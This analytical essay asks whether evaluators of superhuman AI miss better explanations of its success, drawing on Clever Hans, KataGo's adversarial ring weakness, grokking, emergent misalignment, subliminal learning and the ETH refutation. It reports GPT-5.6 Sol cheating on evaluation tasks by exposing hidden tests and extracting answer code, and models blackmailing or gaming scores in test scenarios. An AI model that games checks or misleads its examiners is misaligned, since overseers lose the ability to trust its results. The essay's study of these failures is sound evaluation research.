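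The classifier relied on tags in the corner of the horse pictures, though the natural explanation for its good score was that it had learned what horses look like. The test could not reveal the mistake because the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures and had the same tags. Researchers used the collection for years before anyone noticed. Once a method existed for showing which parts of a picture mattered to the classifier, anyone who saw the highlighted corner would have understood the explanation.

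### A Go program and encircling groups

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is safe. KataGo, a program that learned Go largely by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human, and a weak test set cannot explain its success. A natural explanation is that it has learned to judge which groups are safe, since nobody can play well without doing that.

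*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. The first version tricked KataGo into passing its turn too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose moves without looking ahead. The researchers then blocked that trick and trained another opponent, which got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounded and captured it.

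This opponent won all 1,048 games against a KataGo that did not look ahead. When KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the opponent still won 95.7% of games. When KataGo used ten million steps, the opponent won 72%. Yet the opponent played so badly otherwise that human amateurs could beat it. Experts learned the trick and used it against KataGo without a computer's help.

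*Ars Technica article about go* reports an explanation that KataGo's developer, who posts online as lightvector, suggested in a forum discussion. To judge a group, the network may do something like walking along the stones in every direction and adding up the eyes and empty points it meets. On a ring the walk never ends, so it counts the same points repeatedly, and a group in danger of capture looks very strong. This method works in more than 99.9% of positions in ordinary games, so training rarely penalizes it. The developer offered this as a simplified account of what he believed, and it may not be exactly right.

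According to the same post, the developer had tested other Go programs a couple of years earlier and found that they too had a lot of trouble with ring-shaped groups. So specialists already knew that programs misjudged such positions, but nobody seems to have appreciated that an opponent could steer KataGo into them in almost every game.

The weakness proved much harder to repair than to find. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new opponents against the improved networks. One beat the network of May 2024 in 56% of games, even though KataGo was using 65,536 steps of search per move. Another beat the strongest network of late 2023 in 91% of games when KataGo was using 512 steps per move. It used a completely different trick, in which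 KataGo gave away two stones for nothing.

They also tried nine rounds in which an attacker found a weakness and KataGo trained against it. The final network could beat all but the last of these attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing power, won 81% of its games against it at 512 steps, again with a ring. To a human player, the different rings look almost alike and are equally easy to defend against.

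One suspected cause was the convolutional network, a design that analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists five other strong programs with the same weakness, all of which used this design. Tseng and colleagues therefore built a Go program from a transformer, the design behind most language models, but it also lost to attacks that used rings.

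According to KataGo's training website, the project began using transformer networks in its main training run in August 2026, and they are stronger than the networks they replaced. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results do not settle whether the new networks have the weakness. But their own transformer failed, which is a reason not to assume that the change of design removed it.

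Shin Jin-seo's victory over the Go program KataGo in July 2026 doesn't settle the question either. Shin, the world's top-ranked player, won two games to one with a two-stone head start. According to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 观察者网, he avoided big fights and held on to territory in the deciding game, which is an ordinary way to win at Go.

### A network that adds by turning

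A late explanation can also be good news. Researchers had trained small neural networks on modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. With seven numbers, 0 to 6, the sum of 5 and 4 is 2, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The networks first memorised the sums in their training data and failed on the others. Much later in training, they unexpectedly began to get the others right as well, a pattern researchers call *grokking*.

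Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one of these networks had learned. The network turns each number into a rotation. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 6 and the network is adding 5 and 4. The 5 becomes five-sevenths of a full turn and the 4 becomes four-sevenths. Together they make nine-sevenths of a turn, which ends in the same place as two-sevenths, so the answer is 2. Few people would have listed this as a way to add whole numbers.

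*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the last step, in which the network tries undoing the combined rotation by each possible answer. If p is the number at which the addition wraps round, the score for each possible answer c to the sum of a and b is

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / p)

where k sets how fast the rotations turn. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. If p is 101 and k is 1, the neighbouring answers score 0.998, which is almost a tie. If k is 20, they score only 0.32, but some answers further away score nearly 1. Adding up the scores for several values of k makes the right answer stand out. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight such speeds. It also describes later work in which changing the training settings produced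 networks that added by qualitatively different methods.

The explanation that the network adds by rotation came about a year after researchers first reported grokking. It implies that the network will succeed on untested sums, because rotation works for every pair of numbers. But the same network had earlier memorized its training sums. Someone who checked only those sums would have seen a perfect score both when the network relied on memory and when it used rotation, and could not have told when it became trustworthy on the rest.

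Multiplication took longer to explain. When researchers looked for rotations in networks that multiply, they seemed to find every possible speed at once, and by 2024 the evidence suggested that these networks used a different and less intelligible method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the results looked messy because researchers had used a mathematical tool suited to addition. The networks first turn multiplication into addition, as people once did with logarithms.

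For example, the powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, leave remainders of 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 after division by 7. In this system 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. (Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which also leaves a remainder of 5.) Once the network has converted the numbers to exponents, it can add the exponents by rotation as before. The researchers already had the idea of rotation but missed it here because the way they examined the network obscured it.

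### Surprises about what training changes

Developers often adapt a finished language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on computer code with security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic answers to general questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. It is surprising because one would expect fine-tuning on one kind of task to change mainly how a model does that task. Secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code that the examples presented as educational, so the purpose of the code seems to have mattered as well as the code itself.

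When Owain Evans, one of the researchers, announced the result, he reported that the team had surveyed researchers before publishing it. Respondents read a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and rated how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising. These ratings are better evidence of what people would have predicted than their later recollections, though less exact than probability forecasts. The survey was also easier than the chemists' task, because the right answer was on the list. It doesn't show how many researchers would have thought of the result unprompted, but probably few would have if it struck them as unlikely when they read it.

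Later work has made the effect less mysterious. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning makes models worse on some questions than on others, and that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict its score on that question afterwards. So some of the information needed for a forecast exists before training starts.

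In *Subliminal learning*, also from 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes picked up the love of cats, although the data never mentioned them. Removing every mention of an unwanted trait from the training data may therefore not keep the trait out, although a developer would reasonably have expected it to.

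*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original model fixed and training a small number of added values. If that is right, the danger is narrower than it first seemed. But the effect appeared reliably in models that Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not publish how that service works, so the explanation rests on experiments with other models. The same paper calls the original result surprising, but this is weak evidence about what people expected, because the paper was written after the result was known. A forecast recorded before the experiment would be much stronger evidence.

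### The cases side by side

| Case | What people believed or expected | What somebody found | Who found it, and when | Did it imply untested failures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever Hans | He could calculate, or someone was cheating | He reacted to tiny unconscious movements | Pfungst, under three months after the commission's report | Yes, when nobody he could see knew the answer |
| Image classifier | It recognised horses | It often used a text tag | Lapuschkin and colleagues, years after the pictures' release | Yes, on pictures without the tag |
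| KataGo | It could judge which groups were safe | It misjudged ring-shaped groups | Wang and colleagues, about three years after its first version | Yes |
| Modular addition | No settled view | It combined rotations | Nanda and colleagues, after about a year | No |
| Modular multiplication | It used a less intelligible method | It turned multiplication into addition | *The Discrete-Log Clock*, after about two years | No |
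| Fine-tuning on insecure code | Only the model's coding would change | Its general behaviour got worse | Betley and colleagues, 2025 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on number sequences | Unrelated data could not carry a trait | The trait passed to the student | Cloud and colleagues, 2025 | Yes |

The last two rows describe experiments that contradicted a common assumption about training, rather than successes whose real explanation was found years later. These rows belong in the table because evaluators rely on such assumptions when they conclude that a model that behaves well on the cases they checked will also behave well elsewhere.

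### Testing the induction

One could use Stanford's reasoning to argue that people who judge today's AI systems are probably accepting an explanation and missing a better one, since people who judged surprising performers in the past repeatedly did so.

The table doesn't justify the word "probably", because it includes only cases in which somebody made a surprising discovery. Five of the seven cases implied untested failures. Those five would be 10% of the total if people have judged 50 comparable performers, but 0.1% if they have judged 5,000. Nobody has counted the accepted explanations that held up, and few people would write a paper to confirm, for example, that a horse classifier does look at horses.

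The count is also too low by an unknown amount, because it leaves out faults that nobody has noticed yet. Neither this count nor Stanford's history is based on a fair sample. To get one, researchers could record the accepted explanation for the success of every system that led a major benchmark in a given year, then check ten years later how many of those explanations had survived, though survival would mean only that nobody had found a better explanation.

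Ruhmkorff's complaint that Stanford's three theories of heredity amount to roughly one piece of evidence applies here too. Hans, the image classifier and KataGo all relied on something that accompanied the right answer in the cases people normally tried. Since 1904, anyone could have suspected this of any impressive performer. In the later cases people missed the particular cue, which is a smaller failure of imagination than missing the idea of gene regulation. Rotation is a better example of a method that people might not have listed, but that omission was harmless.

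Some of these explanations were also found faster than those in Stanford's record. Biologists needed better microscopes and several decades to get from gemmules to chromosomes. Pfungst used a tent, blinders and questioners who did not know the answers, and he and Stumpf finished in about seven weeks. Wang and colleagues found the ring trick with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. In both cases the explanation had gone unnoticed mainly because nobody had looked in the right way. That is encouraging for evaluators who are willing to look, but easily found explanations are bound to be over-represented among those found so far. A list of AI cases that goes back only about a decade cannot include explanations that take fifty years to find.

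Like auditing games, the table cannot be used to estimate how often evaluators find flaws that arose by accident. The table includes only flaws that were found, so its success rate is necessarily 100%.

The table supports a weaker conclusion, that a performer can succeed for a long time, satisfy expert judges and still fail on cases the judges have not tried. This has happened in more than one kind of system, so evaluators have no good reason to set the weight of unlisted explanations close to zero, though the table does not establish whether it should be 0.1 or 0.4. The table is more useful for deciding where to look. Each accepted explanation lasted until somebody changed a condition that had held in almost every earlier test. Hans's questioners had nearly always known the answer, the classifier's test pictures had the same tags as its training pictures, and KataGo's opponents had played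 normal Go. In the chemists' tests, the corresponding condition is that a laboratory could settle the question.

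## Whether judges of a superhuman AI are worse placed than past scientists

The chemists seem worse placed than the scientists in Stanford's history, who judged theories that other people had devised about a natural world that stayed the same however they tested it. The chemists have to explain an artificial system that outperforms them at chemistry and that its developers adjusted until it passed tests. However, they can intervene on the system in ways that biologists in 1875 could not intervene on a rabbit, and they may not need to know exactly how it works.

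Dellsén's four signs of a sensitive search (subject matter, willingness to consider rivals, community and time) help compare judges of a superhuman AI with past scientists. The probability that an explanation is missing matters just as much.

### Days instead of decades

The most obvious difference is that people who test an AI model before its release have much less time than past scientists had. Physicists had Fresnel's theory of light for 37 years before Maxwell gave the first rival account of its medium. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days (METR 2026). It tested the model on five tasks, mainly to find out how much the model might speed up AI research, and did not try to assess the model's alignment. The teams in the 2025 auditing game had three days, and they knew there was a flaw to find.

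Suppose searchers have the same chance h of thinking of a certain rival in every week that they look. After t weeks, the sensitivity of their search is

s = 1 − (1 − h)^t

Testers need a 68% chance of having the right idea each week to reach a sensitivity of 0.9 in two weeks. Over 37 years, a weekly chance of 0.12% is enough. Two weeks of testing can therefore match 37 years of nineteenth-century physics only if the testers are more than 500 times as likely to have the right idea in a given week.

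Judges of a superhuman AI may be worse placed than past scientists for some explanations. A tester can put thousands of questions to a model in an afternoon, and Pfungst and Stumpf needed only about seven weeks to explain Clever Hans. The formula is too simple for other explanations, because an idea that depends on a new instrument is very unlikely to occur to anyone until somebody builds the instrument.

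The search also continues after release, when many more people use the model, and what they learn about one model often applies to the next. But developers replace their models frequently, so if a fault takes three years to find, as the ring trick did in KataGo, people may act on a model's claims and move on to its successor before anyone notices the fault.

### Who is looking, and what they can see

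AI research is a far larger field than biology was in Darwin's day, but few people examine any one model closely before its release. Even METR's broad update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has only eleven named contributors. According to its full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

A community can look for rival explanations only for evidence it has seen. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the published version leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible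 interpretations, so more readers would have been especially useful. Darwin, by contrast, published his reasons for pangenesis, so anyone who read them could suggest another theory.

Developers also earn more when people trust their models. The scientists Kuhn described had little reason to replace a theory they worked with every day, but a company's revenue rarely depended on it. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. Anthropic could review and edit the summary for Claude Opus 5.5.

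These arrangements have not stopped METR from disagreeing in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Many others, including competitors and academics who study AI safety, would benefit from finding faults in a leading model. Stanford's evidence suggests that scientific reviewers prefer conventional ideas, whereas in AI safety an unflattering explanation of a model's success can build a researcher's reputation. So evaluators may be more willing than past scientists to consider rival explanations when anyone can query the model, and less willing when only the developer holds the evidence.

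### Systems shaped by the tests

Galton's blood transfusions did not change how rabbits inherited their traits, but developers keep training an AI system until it does well on tests. This training rewards any way of getting a good score, including ways that avoid doing the work.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured ability depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts. METR adds that a model's instructions can affect how often it cheats, so the rate doesn't depend on the model alone.

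In this case the evaluators were looking for cheating and found it. The worry is a kind of cheating that evaluators don't look for and developers therefore never remove. In Dellsén's formula, this lowers p, the probability that the favourable explanation has no serious rival, because systems that merely pass the checks become more common. It also lowers s, because the remaining faults are the ones the usual search misses. If p falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and s stays at 0.5, a search that finds no rival leaves an 18% chance that none exists, instead of 33%. An AI system, unlike nature, might also try to mislead its examiners.

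### Unfamiliar mechanisms

Dellsén's first sign is subject matter, and few subjects seem further from everyday experience than the inside of a large neural network. Even a small network that adds whole numbers turned out to do it by combining rotations.

However, language models learned from human writing, and some of what happens inside them is recognisable. Zare describes a 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues, who found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main differences between these representations roughly matched two scales that psychologists use for human emotions, one from unpleasant to pleasant and the other from calm to excited. This doesn't show that everything in the model is so familiar, because the researchers were looking for emotions, and a search that starts from human concepts tends to miss concepts that humans lack.

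The general reasons a source's unchecked claims might be false are also familiar. People flatter their examiners, cram for tests and behave better when someone is watching. Evaluators can suspect an AI of all of these without understanding neural networks. But they often need to know the particular cue or method to work out which claims are affected. Someone who suspected only that KataGo relied on a shortcut would not have known to worry about rings of stones.

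### When the source thinks of something its judges missed

None of the scientists in Stanford's historical cases had to judge a source that could think of more possibilities in its field than they could. Two results from October 2026 show that people evaluating AI now sometimes have to judge such a source.

The first concerns elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use to sign data so that others can confirm where it came from. The American standards agency NIST published a set of them in 2000, and the certificates that secure much of the web now rely on them. Anyone can calculate part of each curve's definition from a number called a seed, using a hash function, which scrambles the seed in a fixed way. The US National Security Agency supplied the seeds and did not explain where they came from. Some people suspected it had tried many seeds until one produced a curve it could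 secretly break.

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best explanation anyone had for the seeds. Jerry Solinas, a longtime employee of the agency, had supposedly made them by hashing a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Neither he nor the colleague who wrote the code could remember the details. *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* therefore presents the search as a password-cracking challenge, with a $12,000 prize for guessing the sentence.

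In under half an hour, an internal version of Claude worked out that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator, not from a sentence. According to *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026), a program started the generator with the current time, took 20 bytes at a time and tried each batch as a seed until one gave a suitable curve. The seed for the curve P-256 was the 1,842nd batch from a generator started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Valsorda, who had announced the prize, rewrote the program and got the published seeds.

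The discovery makes a secret weakness much less plausible. There are about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda generously assumes the agency could choose from 16 seeds for each second, which gives it about a billion (2³⁰) possibilities. The best-known proposal for hiding a weakness relied on a choice among 2⁷⁰, about a trillion times as many. However, the reconstructed program accepts about twice as many seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for this.

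Programmers know that a random number generator can be started from the clock, so the people searching for the seeds already had the necessary idea, but a witness had led them to look for sentences. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that the employee who gave Claude the problem did not mention the sentence theory. Some of Claude's advantage may therefore have come from not having heard the accepted explanation, and a person who had never heard it might also have done well.

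The second result overturned a belief that rested partly on a failed search. In 3-SAT, you have a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and you must decide whether any combination of true and false satisfies them all. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. The hypothesis is that, for some number c above zero, every method of solving 3-SAT takes at least about 2^(cn) steps.

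Two years before the hypothesis was refuted, Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch wrote a note about it, which he later published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He called the hypothesis widely believed and said he believed it partly because many people had looked for a faster method and failed. He considered this worth noting but not mathematical evidence. He gave the same reason for two other assumptions. One was that there is no substantially faster way to check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the other concerned shortest routes through a network.

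In October 2026, AI systems refuted all three. Some of the improvements were tiny. The new method for the three-number problem takes about n^1.9992 steps instead of n², which would save about 1% on a list of a million numbers if nothing else changed. But the improvement for 3-SAT was a change of kind. The new algorithm takes roughly

2^(n log log n / √(log n))

steps, ignoring constants and smaller factors. The fraction (log log n) / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of steps eventually falls below 2^(cn) for any c you choose.

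Gasarch's note is useful evidence because he wrote it before he knew the outcome. It discussed four beliefs supported by failed searches. Three turned out to be false, and the fourth, that P does not equal NP, is still open. But he published the note because of those failures, so three out of four is not a fair estimate of how often such beliefs are false. Another assumption he favoured, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true.

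Experts had considered that the hypothesis might be false. Seto's *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* reproduces a table in which the computer scientist Ryan Williams gave the hypothesis a 70% chance of being true and a stronger version 25%. Williams had therefore reserved 30% for some faster algorithm, without knowing what it was. The chemists do the same when they give weight to the catch-all hypothesis. This shows that people can sensibly judge that something may be missing from their list without being able to name it.

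Running OpenAI's algorithm could not have revealed the mistake. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that the algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. On any problem that fits in a computer, it behaves like the method it is supposed to beat. People could learn whether it was faster only by following the proof or having a program check it.

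People had not conceived of the algorithm that refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), but it was well within their understanding, and they soon learned to follow it. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), labelled as understood in some parts by humans. On 28 October, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortnow pointed to simpler proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook 2026) describes an 18-page proof that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted about a month later. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively but credit themselves with the main ideas.

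Experts trust a cipher partly because nobody has broken it, so cryptography offers a rough test of whether a longer search is a better one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a recent scheme for digital signatures. It also reports a new attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, which experts have studied since the late 1990s. That attack works only against a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Two cases prove little, but they fit Dellsén's view that a long search misses less.

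All these discoveries concern numbers and codes. An AI system can be far better than its judges at mathematics and still be worse than them at judging sources, so none of the discoveries shows that it can think of more explanations for its own success than its evaluators can. There is some evidence that it can't yet. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

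### Opening the system

People with full access to an AI model can rerun it from the same starting point, change a single word in a question, or alter part of the network, and watch what happens to the answers. Darwin could not do anything similar with a rabbit, which would have meant copying it exactly, removing one kind of gemmule and seeing what its young looked like.

In the study that Zare describes, Sofroniew and colleagues altered the representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. This changed how often the model flattered users, resorted to blackmail in test scenarios, or got a high score without doing the intended task. Experiments like this reveal causes directly and can suggest ones that evaluators hadn't thought of. Someone who had seen only the model's answers might never have considered that an emotion concept could affect whether it cheats.

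Outside evaluators often have less access than this. OpenAI let METR send questions to GPT-5.6 Sol and read its raw written reasoning, but METR's list of what it received does not include the network itself.

Even with complete access, many explanations may remain possible. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks and tried to count every explanation that met the usual standards of the field. One network computed XOR, which takes two inputs and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, then whether only the second is.

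They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR when you remove everything else. The network had only two inner layers of three neurons each, but it contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as steps of logic. On average, each circuit had 535.8 readings that fitted the neurons' activity, or about 45,500 explanations in all. Most contradicted one another about which steps the network performs or where it performs them.

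The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' inner layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with a candidate procedure and looking for it inside the network. They tried two procedures for XOR by hand, and both fitted perfectly. This is a warning for people who study larger models because, as Méloux and colleagues point out, there is no systematic way to choose which procedures to test. A researcher who thought of only one of the two would have found it and might reasonably have stopped there. Looking inside a network gives evaluators much better evidence,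 but they still have to think of the explanations.

Toy networks differ greatly from language models, where the problem might be smaller. Méloux and colleagues answer that anyone who claims this would have to show why. They also suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Some of the 45,500 explanations would probably fail these standards, just as later evidence eliminated theories of heredity.

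### A coarser question

The chemists might reply that they want to know whether to believe the source and don't care which of the 45,500 explanations is right. Many different explanations could give the same answer about whether to believe it. Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar view, that having several explanations does no harm if all of them let people predict and control the system.

For example, suppose the chemists have ten equally probable explanations of the perfect score, and the claim about the gas is true under nine of them. They can then be 90% sure of the claim while being only 10% sure of any one explanation.

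The XOR network is an extreme case of this. All of its explanations agree on the output for every possible pair of inputs, so the number of explanations doesn't affect whether the network is reliable. You can establish its reliability by checking the four input pairs, without looking inside. Stanford's examples are mostly failures to find the true mechanism, so they are weaker evidence about people who ask only whether a source is reliable. Past scientists could ask that question too, and Newton's physics served them well for two centuries.

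But the XOR network has only four possible input pairs, so people can check them all. Suppose they could check every pair except the one in which both inputs are 1. A network that computed OR, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1, would pass those three checks but get the fourth pair wrong. When the checks leave out some cases, explanations that fit the checks can differ on whether the source is reliable, as well as on how it works. The coarser question of whether the source is reliable therefore helps less the further a claim is from the cases people have checked.

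### Which claims put judges in a worse position

Judges of a superhuman AI are well placed when its claim comes with something they can check directly. Valsorda could run a program and compare its output with the published seeds, so he did not need to know why Claude was good at cryptography. A computer-checked proof is similar. For claims like these, it hardly matters that the AI has thought of more possibilities than its judges. The judges may even be better placed than past scientists, who could seldom test a theory of matter or heredity so conclusively.

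Judges are also in a fairly good position when a claim closely resembles many they have tested and they would soon discover an error. Chemists who have tested a model on many ordinary reactions could rely on it for another, much as engineers rely on Newton's physics. They could ask the model the same question in many forms, run a few of the predicted reactions, and stop using it if the results were bad.

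Judges of a superhuman AI are worse placed than past scientists when nobody can check a claim for a long time and training had no way to reward a right answer. The claim about the gas is an example. The chemists can't repeat forty years of storage in a warehouse, however often they rerun the model. The coarser question doesn't help them either if they can't rule out explanations under which the claim is false.

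The comparison therefore depends less on how many evaluators there are, or how open-minded they are, than on whether the tests that shaped the system included claims of the kind in question and whether people can examine the system well enough to separate explanations that make the claim true from those that make it false. The tests did not include claims like the one about the gas, and present methods of looking inside the system may fail to rule out a great many explanations. Biologists could keep pangenesis as a provisional hypothesis while they waited for better microscopes. If the source is right about the gas, the chemists have to decide about the warehouses before they have better tools.

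## Widening the search, and checks that need no complete list

Until better tools arrive, the chemists can try to add the missing explanations to their list, with help from machines, opponents and outsiders. They can also look for checks that work no matter how incomplete the list is.

### Machines that suggest what people leave out

Stanford's evidence is about human scientists, so a search that doesn't follow human habits of thought might find what they miss. Spelda and Stritecky (2021), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Scientific Realism?*, propose using generative adversarial networks for this. These consist of two neural networks. A generator turns random numbers into artificial data, such as a map of matter in the universe, and a discriminator receives a mixture of artificial and real data and estimates which is which. Training them against each other improves both, and ideally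 continues until the discriminator does no better than chance.

The generator can then produce any number of new examples that resemble the real data without copying it. Spelda and Stritecky expect some of them to come from "left out regions", possibilities that fit the evidence but scientists hadn't considered. A theory that also accounts for these examples should be less likely to be replaced later by an unconceived rival.

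Spelda and Stritecky take their main examples from cosmology. One network produced three-dimensional maps of hydrogen about 100,000 times faster than the usual simulations, but it had learned from simulations that already assumed a theory. Such a network can reveal consequences of the theory that nobody had worked out, some of which may be worth testing, but finding these isn't the same as finding a rival theory. Even a network that learned only from observations would produce more data, and someone would still have to think of the theory that explains them. Spelda and Stritecky also acknowledge that generators often cover only part of the range of possibilities, and that nobody can establish in advance that a generator is reliable.

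Simpler searches have sometimes produced surprises. Champion's *Strong Novelty Regained* describes a program that tried out arrangements of crystals, prisms and beam splitters for experiments on entangled photons. The physicists allowed it two crystals. They thought each crystal could produce entanglement in three dimensions, so they expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, but the program found a design with ten. When they studied the design, they realized they had left an event out of their calculation, in which both crystals fire together.

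Champion's other example is closer to the chemists' problem. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a model to predict, partly from mug shots, which defendants judges would detain before trial. They altered artificial faces to change the model's prediction and asked ordinary people what differed. People noticed that the faces the model predicted judges would release looked better groomed or heavier. Earlier research had considered neither feature. Champion calls this eliminating deep ignorance, which means becoming aware of a true claim you had never considered. The chemists need the same kind of help, because they can investigate an explanation once somebody mentions it.

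Language models can now propose hypotheses in words. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which AI agents generate, criticise and rank hypotheses. Researchers asked it how certain mobile pieces of DNA come to exist in many species of bacteria, a question they had already answered but not published. Co-Scientist independently proposed the same mechanism, in which the DNA uses the tails of different viruses. It also suggested drugs for a type of leukaemia, some of which worked against cancer cells in the laboratory. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that experts guided this work and chose which experiments to prioritise, and that tests on cells don't show that a drug helps patients.

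*Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026) describes another system, which proposed existing drugs as treatments for a common cause of blindness. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, the developers knew of no earlier proposal to treat the disease with this type of drug, called a ROCK inhibitor. But they also said the idea was not yet a bold leap like those AI had made in Go. *Kosmos* (2025) describes a third system, which reads about 1,500 papers in a run of up to 12 hours. *When AI Does Science* (2025) treats three of that system's outputs as preliminary hypotheses to test, and concludes that such systems have promise and pitfalls.

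So machines can already suggest good ideas that specialists hadn't published, and sometimes ones they hadn't thought of. That makes machines worth using, but it doesn't show how much they leave out.

### Long lists of similar ideas

An AI system could give the chemists a thousand possible explanations in an afternoon, and they might feel they had covered everything. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, call this kind of mistake the *illusion of exploratory breadth*, in which scientists believe they are exploring all testable hypotheses but are exploring only those that AI tools are good at testing. A large number of new findings makes it harder to notice that the search has narrowed.

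Some evidence suggests that AI-generated ideas are narrow. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 published papers and identified earlier work that had probably inspired each one. They gave nine language models the titles and abstracts of the earlier work and asked for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of research, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Combining existing methods was the main approach in 23% to 39% of the models' ideas and 5% of the human ones.

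This comparison favours the humans in one way, because thousands of teams wrote the papers, while each set of AI ideas came from a single model. *IdeaTaste* (2026) partly addresses this by comparing populations of AI agents with research communities. When the experimenters assigned the agents different directions, four of the six models cited literature up to three times as diverse as the human community's. But no population's ideas were as diverse as the humans'. Giving an AI more to read may therefore do little to widen the range of ideas it proposes.

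Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 26 AI systems propose hypotheses based on recent papers, then asked the researchers who wrote those papers to rate the hypotheses. Models that reason before answering explored a wider range than models that don't, so narrowness isn't a fixed property of AI. But every model was less likely than humans to propose that there was no effect or no relationship. The researchers were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own. Even if a machine proposed the explanation the chemists had missed, they might pass over it because it seemed strange.

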